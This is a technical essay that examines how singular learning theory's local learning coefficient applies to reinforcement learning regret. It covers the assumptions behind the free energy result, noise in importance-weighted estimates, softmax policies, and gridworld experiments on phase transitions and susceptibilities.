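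In maze navigation, the method of Tajwar and colleagues did better with 16 rollouts per prompt than GRPO did with 128. It also matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with two small language models. They limit the method to binary rewards.

When the model can solve every prompt, −log P has the same LLC as the regret, as do the other objectives with a finite, positive slope at P = 1. In the detour problem, that LLC is 1/2. The frozen likelihood of successful rollouts has an LLC of 1 at its minimum, even though its gradient at the current parameters points in the same direction as the gradient of −log P.

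The frozen likelihood is high only if the policy produces each kind of successful rollout about as often as the batch does, whereas the probability P does not depend on which successes the policy produces. Equivalently, −log P is the smallest forward KL to q_w from any distribution that contains only successful rollouts, so the policy can shift probability among successful rollouts without changing it. Davis and Recht make the related objection that the logarithmic objective has no natural reading as maximum likelihood estimation unless each prompt has a single correct answer.

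### Two places for the exponential

The fixed-target methods and the regret posterior of Elliott and colleagues both turn rewards into probabilities with an exponential, but they apply it at different points. Elliott and colleagues first average the regret g(τ) over a policy's rollouts and then exponentiate, which gives a policy the weight exp(−nG(w)). Control as inference exponentiates first. A rollout counts as optimal with probability exp(−g(τ)), and a policy produces an optimal rollout with the average of this probability. The matching loss is

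H(w) = −log E_w[exp(−g(τ))],

where E_w is the average over rollouts from π_w. The probability that n independent rollouts all count as optimal is exp(−nH(w)).

If every possible rollout has a regret between 0 and M, G and H have the same coefficient at an optimal policy. By Jensen's inequality, H(w) ≤ G(w). For the other direction, the curve exp(−g) lies below the straight line that joins its values at 0 and M, so

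exp(−g) ≤ 1 − c·g, with c = (1 − exp(−M))/M.

Averaging over rollouts gives E_w[exp(−g)] ≤ 1 − c·G(w), and since −log(1 − t) ≥ t, we have

c·G(w) ≤ H(w) ≤ G(w).

The low-loss region of each function therefore fits inside that of the other once the tolerance is multiplied by a constant, so G and H have the same λ and m. For M = 1, c is about 0.63. In the detour problem, H is −log(1 − 0.63x²y²), which has the same exponents as the regret. Choosing one exponential over the other changes the effective number of rollouts by less than 40%.

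In random environments a rollout can beat the best expected return by luck, so g can be negative and the bound fails. Suppose a safe action always pays 2, and a gamble pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action is better because the gamble pays only 1.5 on average. The safe action's regret is always 0, and the gamble's is −1 or 2. The average of exp(−g) is 1 for the safe action and about 1.43 for the gamble, so H is lower for the gamble. If a policy gambles with probability u², its expected regret u²/2 has a minimum at u = 0 with λ = 1/2. But H is about −0.43u² near u = 0, so it has a maximum there and its LLC is undefined.

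Levine traces this risk-seeking to the unrealistic assumption that the agent can influence its luck. Conditioning on everything having gone well changes the probabilities of the environment's outcomes as well as those of the actions. In the example, with T = 1 and a reference that gambles half the time, the target contains about 20 wins for every lost gamble, although the environment produces wins and losses equally often. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and changes only the policy, which leads back to maximizing reward with a penalty for diverging from the reference.

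The penalised objective is still a reverse KL up to a constant, but in a random environment there may be no policy that reproduces the target. The forward and reverse KL then have different minima. In the gambling example, the policy that minimises the reverse KL gambles 38% of the time, compared with 59% for the policy that minimises the forward KL. The result that their coefficients are equal no longer applies, because it compares the two losses at a shared minimum.

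Exponential weights cause the same problem in reward-weighted regression. Štrupl and colleagues show that transforming the rewards with an increasing function such as the exponential can change the optimal policy, contrary to earlier claims. In the gambling example, weighting by exp(reward) multiplies the odds of gambling by 1.43 each round, so the policy converges to always gambling. Weighting by the reward itself reduces the odds by a quarter each round, so the policy converges to the safe action.

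### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the reward does not determine a single target distribution. In the detour problem, regret is zero for every mixture of direct rollouts and successful detours. A divergence from one distribution is zero only when the policy matches that distribution, so the regret cannot be a multiple of such a divergence. A fixed target requires selecting one of these mixtures, for example through a reference policy, the starting point of reward-weighted regression, or the frozen rollouts of the trained agent.

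In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert limits the equivalence with reverse KL to objectives that include the penalty. This excludes many current training runs. According to the lecture, early recipes for reasoning models often dropped the penalty, and the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it. In a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero.

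The starting model can still influence the result. Lambert reports a finding that, among policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends to reach those closest to the original model in KL divergence. But this tendency does not give a formula for a target distribution. A researcher could pick a reference and a temperature after the run and compute a coefficient, but the network would probably not be at a minimum of the resulting loss.

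## Which assumptions the regret result needs and when they fail

The regret gives every policy a single loss, but the free energy formula built on it holds only under certain conditions, several of which fail in real training runs. Elliott and colleagues restated these conditions in a November 2026 revision of their paper. Four of them connect the LLC to the posterior: no rollout may beat the optimal return, the noise on suboptimal plateaus must be small, the rollouts must be independent, and the behaviour policies must settle on a policy that is not optimal. None of the four affects the definition of the LLC, because the revision defines it from G alone, as the volume exponent of G(w) − G(w₀) at a local minimum w₀. Softmax policies do raise a problem for the definition, because their regret may have no minimum at finite weights.

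When the four conditions fail, the target of the SGLD estimate does not change. The chain targets the annealed posterior, which depends on G and not on Gₙ, so noise in a fixed set of rollouts does not affect it. But the failures do invalidate the argument that a Bayesian learner with n rollouts would favour policies with a low coefficient.

### Why noise matters near an optimal policy

After n rollouts, most of the posterior mass around an optimal policy lies where n·G(w) is of order 1. But the posterior depends on the importance-weighted estimate Gₙ, so the formula holds only if the noise in n·Gₙ(w) is also of order 1 there.

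Elliott and colleagues ensure this by assuming that no reachable rollout earns more than the optimal return from its start state. Each rollout contributes f, its importance weight times its regret, to the estimate. Under the assumption, f is never negative. If importance weights near the optimal policies also never exceed M and regrets never exceed g_max, then f² ≤ M·g_max·f. The average of f is G(w), so the average of f² is at most M·g_max·G(w). The sum of f over n rollouts therefore has a standard deviation of at most √(M·g_max·n·G(w)), which is of order 1 wherever n·G(w) is.

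The detour problem meets the assumption, since no rollout there returns more than 1.

### What the revision corrected

The January 2026 version measured the regret of a rollout against R_max, the best expected return averaged over all start states. It assumed that the rollouts of an optimal policy almost always have zero regret, and claimed that this assumption holds in every deterministic environment. The proof uses a deterministic policy that produces a given rollout with probability one, but such a policy exists only if every episode starts in the same state.

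Episodes in the paper's own gridworld start from random positions. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, multiplied by a discount factor for every step after the first. With a factor of 0.98, an optimal agent earns 1 from a cell next to the goal and about 0.68 from a cell 20 steps away. If these were the only starts and were equally likely, R_max would be about 0.84. Each of the optimal agent's rollouts would then have a regret of −0.16 or +0.16 rather than zero.

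This would distort the posterior. Suppose two equally short routes lead from the far start to the goal, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. With 10,000 rollouts, n·Gₙ would differ by about 22.5 (one standard deviation) between a candidate that always takes one route and a candidate that always takes the other. The posterior would put about e^22.5 times as much weight on the candidate whose route happened to appear less often, although both are optimal. Here, measuring each rollout against V*(s₀) removes the difference by giving every optimal rollout zero regret.

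The revision also strengthened the assumption, which originally covered only the rollouts of optimal policies. The noise argument requires f to be non-negative for the rollouts of nearby policies as well, so the new assumption covers every rollout that some policy can produce.

### A lottery that beats the optimum

The revised assumption holds in every deterministic environment but can fail in random ones. The following example is not from a published source.

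A safe arm always pays 1, and a lottery arm pays 0 or 2 at even odds. Both arms are worth 1 on average, so every policy is optimal and G is zero everywhere. However, a winning lottery rollout has regret −1 and a losing one has regret +1. Suppose the behaviour policy plays the lottery half the time, and consider a candidate that plays it with probability p. Each recorded lottery rollout has importance weight 2p, and safe rollouts contribute nothing, so

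n·Gₙ = 2p · (losses − wins).

With n = 10,000, the data contain about 5,000 lottery rollouts, and the number of losses minus the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 71. The noise in n·Gₙ is therefore about 141p, while the complexity term for a coefficient of 1/2 is (1/2) log n, or about 4.6. The mismatch grows with more data because the noise grows as √n and the complexity term only as log n. At a million rollouts, the noise is about 1,414p and the complexity term is about 6.9.

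Because G is zero everywhere, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior stays equal to the prior. Instead, the posterior concentrates near p = 1 if the lottery happened to win more often than it lost, and near p = 0 otherwise. With a uniform prior on p, the average free energy is about −√(n/π) + (1/2) log n, up to a constant. At n = 10,000 this is about −52, while the formula gives 0.

A term in √n also appears in supervised learning. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study models in which several different distributions fit the truth equally well. In their example, a single sigmoid unit, which can only rise or only fall, is fitted to a symmetric bump. The two best fits are mirror images of each other. By chance, one of them fits any finite sample slightly better, and the posterior concentrates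 there. The average free energy gains a term −μ√n, where μ depends on how much the log-likelihoods of the best fits fluctuate relative to each other. They also prove that Watanabe's variance condition never holds when the best distribution is not unique. Elliott and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem and name this work as a possible starting point.

Exact ties between a safe and a risky action may be rare, so the behaviour near a tie matters more. Suppose the lottery pays 2 slightly less than half the time, so that it is worth 1 − δ on average. The regret is then δp. The signal in n·Gₙ is nδp and the noise is still about √(2n)·p, so the signal exceeds the noise after about n = 2/δ² rollouts, which is 200 for δ = 0.1 and 20,000 for δ = 0.01. A winning rollout still beats the optimum, so the assumption fails for every δ. However, the average of f² is 2p², which is at most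 (2/δ)·G. The theorem derives the same kind of bound from its assumption, so the formula should still hold for large enough n. The assumption is therefore stronger than necessary in this example, but the number of rollouts needed grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

### Suboptimal plateaus

The theory is supposed to explain why an agent stays on a plateau of poor performance and then leaves it. On such a plateau, even the best nearby policy makes mistakes, so f is not close to zero and the argument from non-negativity no longer applies. The revision therefore requires a separate condition, relative finite variance, which says that near the plateau policy w₀ the average of [f(w) − f(w₀)]² is at most a constant times G(w) − G(w₀). Elliott and colleagues prove that this condition holds at optimal policies, given bounded regrets and importance weights. At other policies it is an assumption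 to check for each plateau.

The condition compares how quickly the agent's behaviour changes with how quickly its regret rises as the parameters move away from w₀. It fails if the behaviour changes quickly while the regret barely rises.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives a supervised example with one parameter a. The truth is a Gaussian centred at the origin of a plane, and the model is a Gaussian of the same width centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance between the two centres is a⁴ + 1, so near a = 0 the model moves almost along a circle around the truth. Its distribution changes in proportion to a, but its loss rises only by a⁴/2. The sampling noise, of order √n·a, balances the loss term, of order n·a⁴, when a is about n^(−1/6). The error above the best possible loss then shrinks as n^(−2/3),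 instead of the usual 1/n.

The following reinforcement learning version does not come from a published source. A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a sign shows which. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. An agent that follows the sign always gets 1, so no rollout can beat the optimum, and the environment is deterministic once the episode has started. Suppose the network's output does not depend on the sign, because the ReLU unit that would process it outputs zero at the current weights and all nearby ones. The agent then opens the left door with some probability p, and its regret is 1/2 for every p.

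With a behaviour policy that picks each door half the time, each failure at the left door counts 2p and each failure at the right door counts 2(1 − p). After 10,000 rollouts, the numbers of left-door and right-door failures typically differ by about 71, so n·Gₙ differs by about 141 between always opening the left door and always opening the right one, as in the lottery. The policies on the plateau are equally bad but behave differently, and the posterior favours the one that looks best on the sample.

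The condition holds when the regret rises quadratically in every direction from w₀ and f changes smoothly, because [f(w) − f(w₀)]² then rises at most quadratically and its ratio to the regret stays bounded. Degenerate plateaus, which singular learning theory was developed to handle, need separate analysis.

Even when the condition holds, noise affects when the posterior leaves a plateau. The January version omitted the factor exp(−nβGₙ(w₀)) from its formula for the posterior mass, although its free energy formula included the corresponding term. The revision adds the factor. It depends on Gₙ, whose error is of order 1/√n, so the exponent has noise of order √n. In the earlier example, with δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the posterior switches policies at about 9,118 rollouts. If each rollout's contribution to the difference in regret has a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise at that point is about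 29, compared with an expected difference of 91. One standard deviation either way moves the switch to about 6,400 or 12,900 rollouts.

The revision also restricts the formula for average regret used to derive the estimator of λ. At an optimal policy, the inverse temperature β may tend to any finite limit as long as nβ grows without bound. On a plateau, β must tend to zero, as 1/log n does, so that the noise term vanishes.

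### Rollouts that depend on earlier rollouts

The theorem assumes that the sequence of behaviour policies w₁, w₂, … is fixed in advance, but in a real run each wᵢ depends on the earlier rollouts.

The estimate Gₙ remains unbiased. The history of the first i − 1 rollouts determines wᵢ, apart from any randomness in the optimiser that does not affect the next rollout. The next rollout then comes from q_wᵢ. If this policy can produce every rollout with nonzero regret that the candidate could, the importance weight corrects for the policy whatever the history was, and the rollout's contribution f has mean G(w) given that history. Averaging over histories shows that Gₙ(w) also has mean G(w). The deviations f − G(w) form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given everything before it. They are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances,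 as it would be for independent rollouts.

The central limit step in the proof no longer applies, because Lyapunov's theorem requires independence. The natural replacement is a martingale central limit theorem, which statisticians already use to analyse adaptive experiments. The version in *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025) requires a Lyapunov condition on the moments of each term given the past, which ensures that no single term dominates. It also requires the sum of the variances given the past, suitably scaled, to converge to a constant.

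A training run can easily violate the requirement on the variances. Suppose that, in the detour problem, chance early in training determines whether the policy settles at failing in 1 episode out of 16 or 1 out of 100. For a candidate with failure probability r, each rollout's contribution then has variance 15r² or 99r², respectively. The total variance converges to a random number, and across many runs the noise in Gₙ follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) lists convergence of the variance as one of two conditions on which almost all martingale central limit theorems rely. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) makes the same point about importance-weighted estimates, which are unbiased but not generally normally distributed, even in large samples. It restores normality by weighting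 the observations unequally, depending on the history.

If data collection stabilizes predictably, normality returns without reweighting. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026) proves this for an experiment that chooses its subjects adaptively, under a stability assumption it describes as sufficient but not necessary. A run that always ends at the same behaviour policy would resemble this case.

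These results are not enough for the regret theorem, because its noise depends on the candidate parameter w and has to behave well for all nearby candidates at once. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) proves a martingale central limit theorem that is uniform over the possible environments, but not over candidate parameters.

The leading terms of the free energy may not need normality. This argument is a sketch, not a published proof. In suitable coordinates, Gₙ equals G plus a noise term √G · ξₙ/√n. Elliott and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the noise in nβGₙ by half of nβG plus half of βξₙ². The posterior mass therefore lies between the masses that the exact regret would give with nβ/2 and with 3nβ/2, up to a factor that depends only on the largest value of ξₙ². Changing nβ by a constant factor changes λ log n only by a constant. So the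 leading terms remain λ log n − (m − 1) log log n if ξₙ stays bounded in probability across the region, whatever its distribution.

The martingale property gives this bound for a single candidate near an optimal policy, because the variances add up and each is at most M·g_max·G(w), as before. The proof still needs to extend the bound to all nearby candidates at once. This seems achievable by applying the same argument to each coefficient of the power series for f, if training keeps its behaviour policies within a region where the importance weights are bounded.

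### Behaviour policies that become optimal

The proof also assumes that the behaviour parameters wᵢ converge to an interior point of the parameter set whose policy is not optimal. It needs this assumption because the importance weights on rare failures grow without limit as the behaviour policy stops failing. Successful training violates the assumption, since its later rollouts come from policies that approach optimality.

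The table shows how much this matters in the detour problem for n = 10,000, if the behaviour policy's failure probability falls with the number i of rollouts so far (ignoring the first few, where the formulas would give too high a value).

| Failure probability at rollout i | Expected failures | Typical error in Gₙ | Does the free energy still grow like λ log n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√i | about 200 | 8% | yes |
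| 1/i | about 10 | 71% | yes |
| 1/i² | fewer than 2 | close to 100% | no |

With a failure probability of 1/√i, the error shrinks as n grows, and the formula holds although the assumption fails. With 1/i, the relative error never shrinks, but it only multiplies n by a random factor of order 1, which adds a bounded amount to the free energy. With 1/i², the chance of any failure after the hundredth rollout is about 1%, however long the run continues. After the last failure, n·Gₙ stays constant for every candidate, so further rollouts add nothing to the posterior. The formula breaks down when the failure probabilities have a finite sum, as they do for 1/i² but not for 1/i.

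Gradient descent on a softmax policy falls on the safe side of this boundary, at least in the simplest case, where a policy chooses between a right and a wrong action using a single score θ and errs with probability r = 1/(1 + e^θ). For small r, the slope of the regret in θ is about −r, so each step raises θ by an amount proportional to r. As a result, r falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, as in the middle row. In a large network, some mistakes may disappear much faster than others, and if so, the recorded rollouts would contain almost no evidence about those that disappeared early.

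### Where the definition itself fails

In the same example, θ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps and never converges, because the policy becomes exactly optimal only as θ goes to infinity. Regret keeps decreasing as θ grows, so the policy at any finite θ is not at a local minimum and has no regret coefficient.

Elliott and colleagues assume that the parameter set is compact, so the regret has a minimum. For the one-score policy, a bound of θ ≤ B places the minimum at θ = B. Just below that point the regret rises linearly, so the length of the low-regret interval is proportional to ε, and λ = 1. This exponent mainly reflects the bound, not the policy. At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the interval runs from about θ = 4.6 to B, and its length grows with ε at an effective exponent of about 0.19 if B = 10 and about 0.07 if B = 20.

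When the weights are bounded, the main assumption also applies to no parameter setting. Even the best policy in the set makes some mistakes, so no parameter setting attains the optimal return V*(s₀) with probability one. The best policy is then a suboptimal local minimum as the theorem defines it, and the variance condition for plateaus applies to it. This condition holds in the one-score example.

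SGLD still gives an estimate for a softmax policy. With the gridworld settings (nβ = 1,000 and a localisation strength of 200), a perfect sampler started at θ = 3, where the policy chooses the wrong action 4.7% of the time, would drift towards larger θ and return an estimate of about −8. Started at θ = 10, it would return about 0.0001, even though the policy prefers the same action at both points. An estimate is therefore convincing only if training has reached a region where the regret barely falls and the sampler's steps are small compared with the distance to any noticeably better policy.

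A KL penalty against a reference policy removes the problem, because the penalised objective is largest at a policy that still takes every action the reference takes. In the one-score example, this policy lies at a finite θ. However, the coefficient then describes the penalised objective, not the regret.

Finally, the regret result requires the rewards, the transitions and the network to be analytic. Elliott and colleagues list smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and GeLU as qualifying examples. The convolutional network in their experiments uses ReLU units and max pooling, which have kinks. Away from the kinks the network is analytic, so the volume law applies at any minimum whose neighbourhood contains no kink. At a minimum on a kink, Hironaka's theorem does not directly apply, so the standard argument that the volume follows a power of ε with a rational exponent is unavailable.

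## What the estimates on gridworld agents show

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction of stepwise training in a gridworld small enough to calculate any policy's regret exactly. Regret fell in steps, and the LLC estimates rose at each step. But other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and some of the measured values fit the posterior account badly.

### The cheese in the corner

The agent is a mouse that tries to reach a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid surrounded by a wall. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it in place. The mouse and the cheese start in different cells, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The mouse receives a reward of γ^(T−1) if it reaches the cheese on step T, where γ is the discount factor, and no reward if it runs out of time.

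The cheese appears in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell otherwise, where α is a mixing parameter. At α = 0 the agent learns to walk to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is somewhere else, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. At α = 1 the corner has no special role. Intermediate values give the agent a reason to learn about the corner first and the cheese later.

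The policy network receives the grid as an image, passes it through 15 convolutional layers and a few fully connected ones, and outputs a score for each of the four moves. Elliott and colleagues trained it with plain REINFORCE. A run had 8,138 updates, each using 614,400 moves, and took about three hours on one GPU.

Starting from random movement, the agents settled into a few recognisable policies:

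- **Phase 1:** move up or left with equal probability, whatever the state.
- **Phase 2a:** take a shortest path to the corner and ignore the cheese.
- **Phase 2b:** take a shortest path to the corner, and pass through the cheese if it is on the way.
- **Phase 3:** take a shortest path to the cheese, which is optimal.

To detect the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues treated a policy as a point in a space with 4 × 14,520 = 58,080 coordinates, one for each move in each state. Phase 1 is a single point, and the other phases are flat regions. A checkpoint counts as being in a phase if its distance from the point or region is less than 15% of the largest possible distance. The measured timing of the phases depends somewhat on this threshold. For thresholds from 8% to 16%, the gap between the starts of phases 2b and 3 stays within 25% of its value at 15%, but the gap between the starts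 of phases 1 and 2b grows by up to 43% as the threshold falls. Above 16%, the method detects phase 2b too early, because the threshold exceeds the distance between phases 1 and 2b.

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents for each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). Agents reached phase 1 early in every combination. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped phase 2b and went straight to phase 3. For the LLC estimates, they chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these values most often produced both transitions.

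### The estimates in each phase

The researchers trained 25 agents with different random seeds and ran the sampler on about six checkpoints per phase, using the settings described earlier, including nβ = 1,000. At five GPU hours per checkpoint, the sampling took up to 2,250 GPU hours, compared with about 75 for training the agents.

| Phase | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Highest possible estimate |
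|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 | 350 |
| 2b | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 | 490 |
| 3 | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 | 860 |

The estimates are from Elliott and colleagues. The regrets come from adding up the discounted returns of the ideal phase policies over all start states, without a time limit, and are not published figures.

Each estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret during sampling, so the phase 3 mean corresponds to an average loss of about 0.33 of return. That is nearly the whole difference in return between phase 3 and phase 2b. The sampler was therefore exploring a region where the agent often fails, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit as losses go to zero. The estimates are better read as measures of how easily a perturbation of this size damages the policy.

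The last column of the table follows from the same arithmetic. A policy cannot lose more return than it earns, so no estimate can exceed 1,000 times the return of the trained policy. This ceiling rises as regret falls, which could in principle be enough to make the estimates rise in steps. But it doesn't explain most of the rise, because between phases 1 and 3 the ceiling grows by a factor of 2.5 and the estimates grow by a factor of nearly 12.

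Elliott and colleagues also checked that the estimates are not just a linear rescaling of regret. If they were, the LLC would rise by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions. In the 23 runs that showed all three phases, the two rates differed significantly (p ≈ 0.0001). Based on the regrets in the table, the LLC rises by about 700 per unit of regret at the first transition and about 540 at the second, so the relationship is nonlinear but fairly close to linear.

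### Estimates that change while the policy does not

The LLC estimate falls gradually late in phase 3 in every run, although the policy and its regret barely change. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent moving towards simpler representations of the same policy. Many weight settings compute the same policy, and when their regret is equal, the free energy formula favours those with the lowest coefficient.

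A follow-up study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), reports how far the estimate fell between the first and last checkpoints of phase 3. It fell in 29 of the 30 agents trained at α = 0.6, and the median agent ended at 36% of its starting value. At α = 1 it fell in all 28 agents, and the median agent ended at 27%.

Of the observations, this one fits the posterior account best, since the ceiling on the estimates doesn't change during phase 3. But increasing confidence could also produce it. A softmax policy can keep preferring the same moves while the gaps between its scores grow, and then the same random change in the weights flips fewer moves. The estimate shrinks for this reason in the one-score policy discussed earlier. The overall size of the weights did grow steadily during training, from about 70 to 77. Elliott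 and colleagues use that growth to show that the LLC doesn't simply track weight size. They are right about the staircase, but confidence could still contribute to the late fall.

Comparing differently trained agents under one loss requires running the estimator with values of α and γ other than those used in training. Elliott and colleagues justify this by noting that an optimal policy in this environment is optimal for every α and γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the trained point remains a minimum when the loss changes.

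They also estimated the LLC at α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret there, so regret cannot explain a change in the estimate between them. The transition still often appeared as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. This is good evidence that the estimator detects something about the network that regret does not measure, although the estimates varied much more than before, both within and between seeds.

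### Susceptibilities

The follow-up study used susceptibilities to examine what changes inside the network at each phase. A susceptibility measures how the posterior average of some quantity responds to a small change in the problem. The idea comes from statistical physics, and Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a grid of interacting spins divided by a wall with one small gap. At intermediate temperatures, a nudge to one spin in the left half affects that half more than 25 times as strongly as the right half, so one can infer the wall from the responses alone.

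For the mouse, the quantity is the rise in regret when only the weights of one component C vary, for example one layer. Its average, multiplied by nβ, estimates the LLC of that component alone. The change in the problem is a slightly higher chance h of starting in one particular state s. The susceptibility is the derivative of the average with respect to h, divided by nβ, and it equals a covariance:

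χ_C(s) = Cov(rise in regret from varying C, G − G_s),

where G is the ordinary regret and G_s is the regret when every episode starts in s. The covariance form means that the samples around one checkpoint serve for all 14,520 start states.

Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that more practice in state s would make the component more complex, and a negative one as a sign that more practice would make it simpler. A simple example shows why this interpretation needs care. Suppose the component has one weight c, the ordinary regret is kc², and the regret from state s is k_s·c². Ignoring the localisation term, the susceptibility is (k − k_s)/(2k(nβ)²), so it is negative whenever errors in c cause more regret from state s than on average. But the LLC is 1/2 for every mixture of start states, and so is its estimate if the new regret is used throughout. The susceptibility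 is nonzero only because, by definition, it still measures the old regret when the mixture changes. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that an exact LLC is a rational number and cannot change continuously, and they describe susceptibilities as probes of the landscape at the sampler's finite scale.

### What changes inside the network

The network's 197,444 weights fall into six components: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer. In phase 1, most of the LLC came from the last two components. That makes sense, because the policy ignores the image in this phase and the convolutional blocks hardly affect it. When phase 2 began, the LLC of the convolutional blocks rose sharply and made up most of the total. All six components peaked at the start of phase 3.

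Even in phase 1, the susceptibilities separated the states where the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both from the rest. These are the only states where the phase 1 policy can earn a reward. At the start of phase 3, the states formed two clusters, split the same way. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine from phase 2 for the states it already handles and adds a more complex one for the others. The two clusters merged during phase 3, as the LLC fell.

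At α = 1 no group of states starts with an advantage, yet 79% of 101 agents still treated one or two of the four straight-line directions differently from the rest. The initial weights mostly determined which directions. Agents with the same initial weights but different random rollouts had almost identical patterns of susceptibilities.

To see whether these clusters correspond to real differences in computation, Elliott and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for a given state, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They then added a multiple of the difference to the original activations and found the smallest multiple that stopped the agent from heading for the cheese. In 79 agents trained at α = 1, the directions singled out by the susceptibilities needed a larger multiple from the third convolutional block onwards. In the second fully connected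 layer, this was true of 76% of agents. The second block showed no significant difference, and the first showed a small difference the other way.

They could also influence which direction the network treated differently. When 30% of the training episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese and the rest were sampled uniformly, 77 of 100 agents treated only this direction differently, compared with about 15% under uniform training.

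But the two methods disagree in several places. At α = 0.5, two directions resisted steering even in agents whose susceptibilities didn't single out those directions. By the end of training at α = 1, the clusters had almost disappeared, with distinguished directions in only 2 of 97 agents, but the difference in resistance persisted. Agents that skipped phase 2 showed more of this difference than agents that visited it, the opposite of what we would expect if the difference were left over from that phase. Elliott and colleagues list these results as unexplained.

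In phase 1, the susceptibilities of about 20 states formed streaks away from those of the other states with no reward. In these states, the cheese is one cell below or one cell to the right of the top-left corner, and the mouse starts along the other wall that meets that corner. When Elliott and colleagues removed these states from the training data, the share of agents that reached phase 3 by the end of training fell from 91% to 67%. When they instead removed the mirror-image states at the bottom-right corner, the share was 89%.

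A tiny group of states, identified before they affected the policy, had a large effect on later learning. In these states, an agent that has learned to walk to the corner ends up right beside the cheese, so they may simply be where it can most easily discover that moving away from the corner can earn reward. The control does not test this explanation, because a corner-seeking agent never approaches the bottom-right corner.

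Elliott and colleagues caution that their method assumes that the posterior is a good model of training, that the environment rewards optimal play without luck, and that results from one small grid carry over to richer settings. Their conclusions also depend on which quantity and which change to the problem they chose. They have not systematically varied the sampler settings to check whether the clusters persist. Sampling took about 9,000 GPU hours, three times as many as training all the models. They also tried to use susceptibilities to design start-state distributions that would reshape phase 3, but did not get clear results.

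### Minima or saddles

An LLC is defined at a local minimum of the regret, and there are reasons to doubt that the plateaus of phases 1 and 2b are local minima.

In phase 1 the agent would do better if it moved left whenever the cheese was directly to its left. To learn this, it must both detect the cheese and act on the detection. Suppose weight a controls the detection and weight b controls the action, and the regret changes by −ab. At a = b = 0 the slope is zero because changing either weight alone has no effect, but changing both in the same direction lowers the regret. This point is a saddle, and gradient descent can spend a long time near it before the regret falls.

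The estimate may not reveal a saddle. With a localisation strength of 2,000 (strong enough to keep the sampler nearby) and nβ = 1,000, a perfect sampler would return −1/3 for these two weights. In a full network, the other weights add positive contributions, so a few directions of descent could not be detected from a total of 28. The positive estimates in phase 1 therefore don't establish that this phase is a minimum.

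The choice of settings makes this harder to detect, because one of the three sampling failures that Elliott and colleagues tried to avoid was the sampler training the agent. A sampler that keeps finding better policies has gone too far if it started at a local minimum. At a saddle, better policies exist nearby, and settings that stop the sampler from finding them hide the evidence that the point is a saddle.

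Phase 2b has a different problem, because its plateau can be an almost flat stretch of a long descent. The agent almost never moves right or down, even when it is just to the left of the cheese and would gain by moving right. The regret therefore falls as the probability of that move rises, but the slope is close to zero when that probability is close to zero.

Elliott and colleagues state that their estimator makes sense near any local minimum, but they do not claim to have shown that the plateaus are minima. According to the follow-up study, checkpoints before phase 3 may be only approximate minima. The study reports the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, only in phase 3. Because the trace is the sum of all curvatures, it can be positive even at a saddle. The sign of the smallest curvature at checkpoints in phases 1 and 2b would be a more direct test of whether they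 are minima.

### Does the staircase favour the posterior account?

The LLC could also rise as regret falls for a simpler reason. The phase 1 policy ignores the image, so random changes to most of the network raise its regret only slightly. The phase 3 policy responds to the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, so random changes can disrupt it in many more ways. Estimates would rise under any training method that starts with an input-independent policy and ends with a good one, whether or not the method is related to a posterior.

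The posterior account makes a more specific claim, which is that the coefficients and regrets determine when each phase is preferred. Elliott and colleagues don't test this quantitatively, but their numbers allow a rough check. If the mean estimates are treated as true coefficients, the free energy formula gives these critical sample sizes:

| Comparison | Rise in LLC | Fall in regret | Critical sample size |
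|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2b | 97.8 | 0.139 | about 6,100 rollouts |
| Phase 2b to phase 3 | 202.5 | 0.373 | about 4,600 rollouts |
| Phase 1 to phase 3 | 300.3 | 0.513 | about 5,000 rollouts |

On these numbers, the posterior would move directly from phase 1 to phase 3 at about 5,000 rollouts. Phase 2b would have more posterior mass than phase 1 only after 6,100 rollouts, when phase 3 would already have more than both. The posterior would therefore never concentrate on phase 2b, although the agents spent a long time in it. The significant difference that Elliott and colleagues found between the two rates implies the same, because the posterior skips a middle phase whenever the first step adds more complexity per unit of regret removed than the second.

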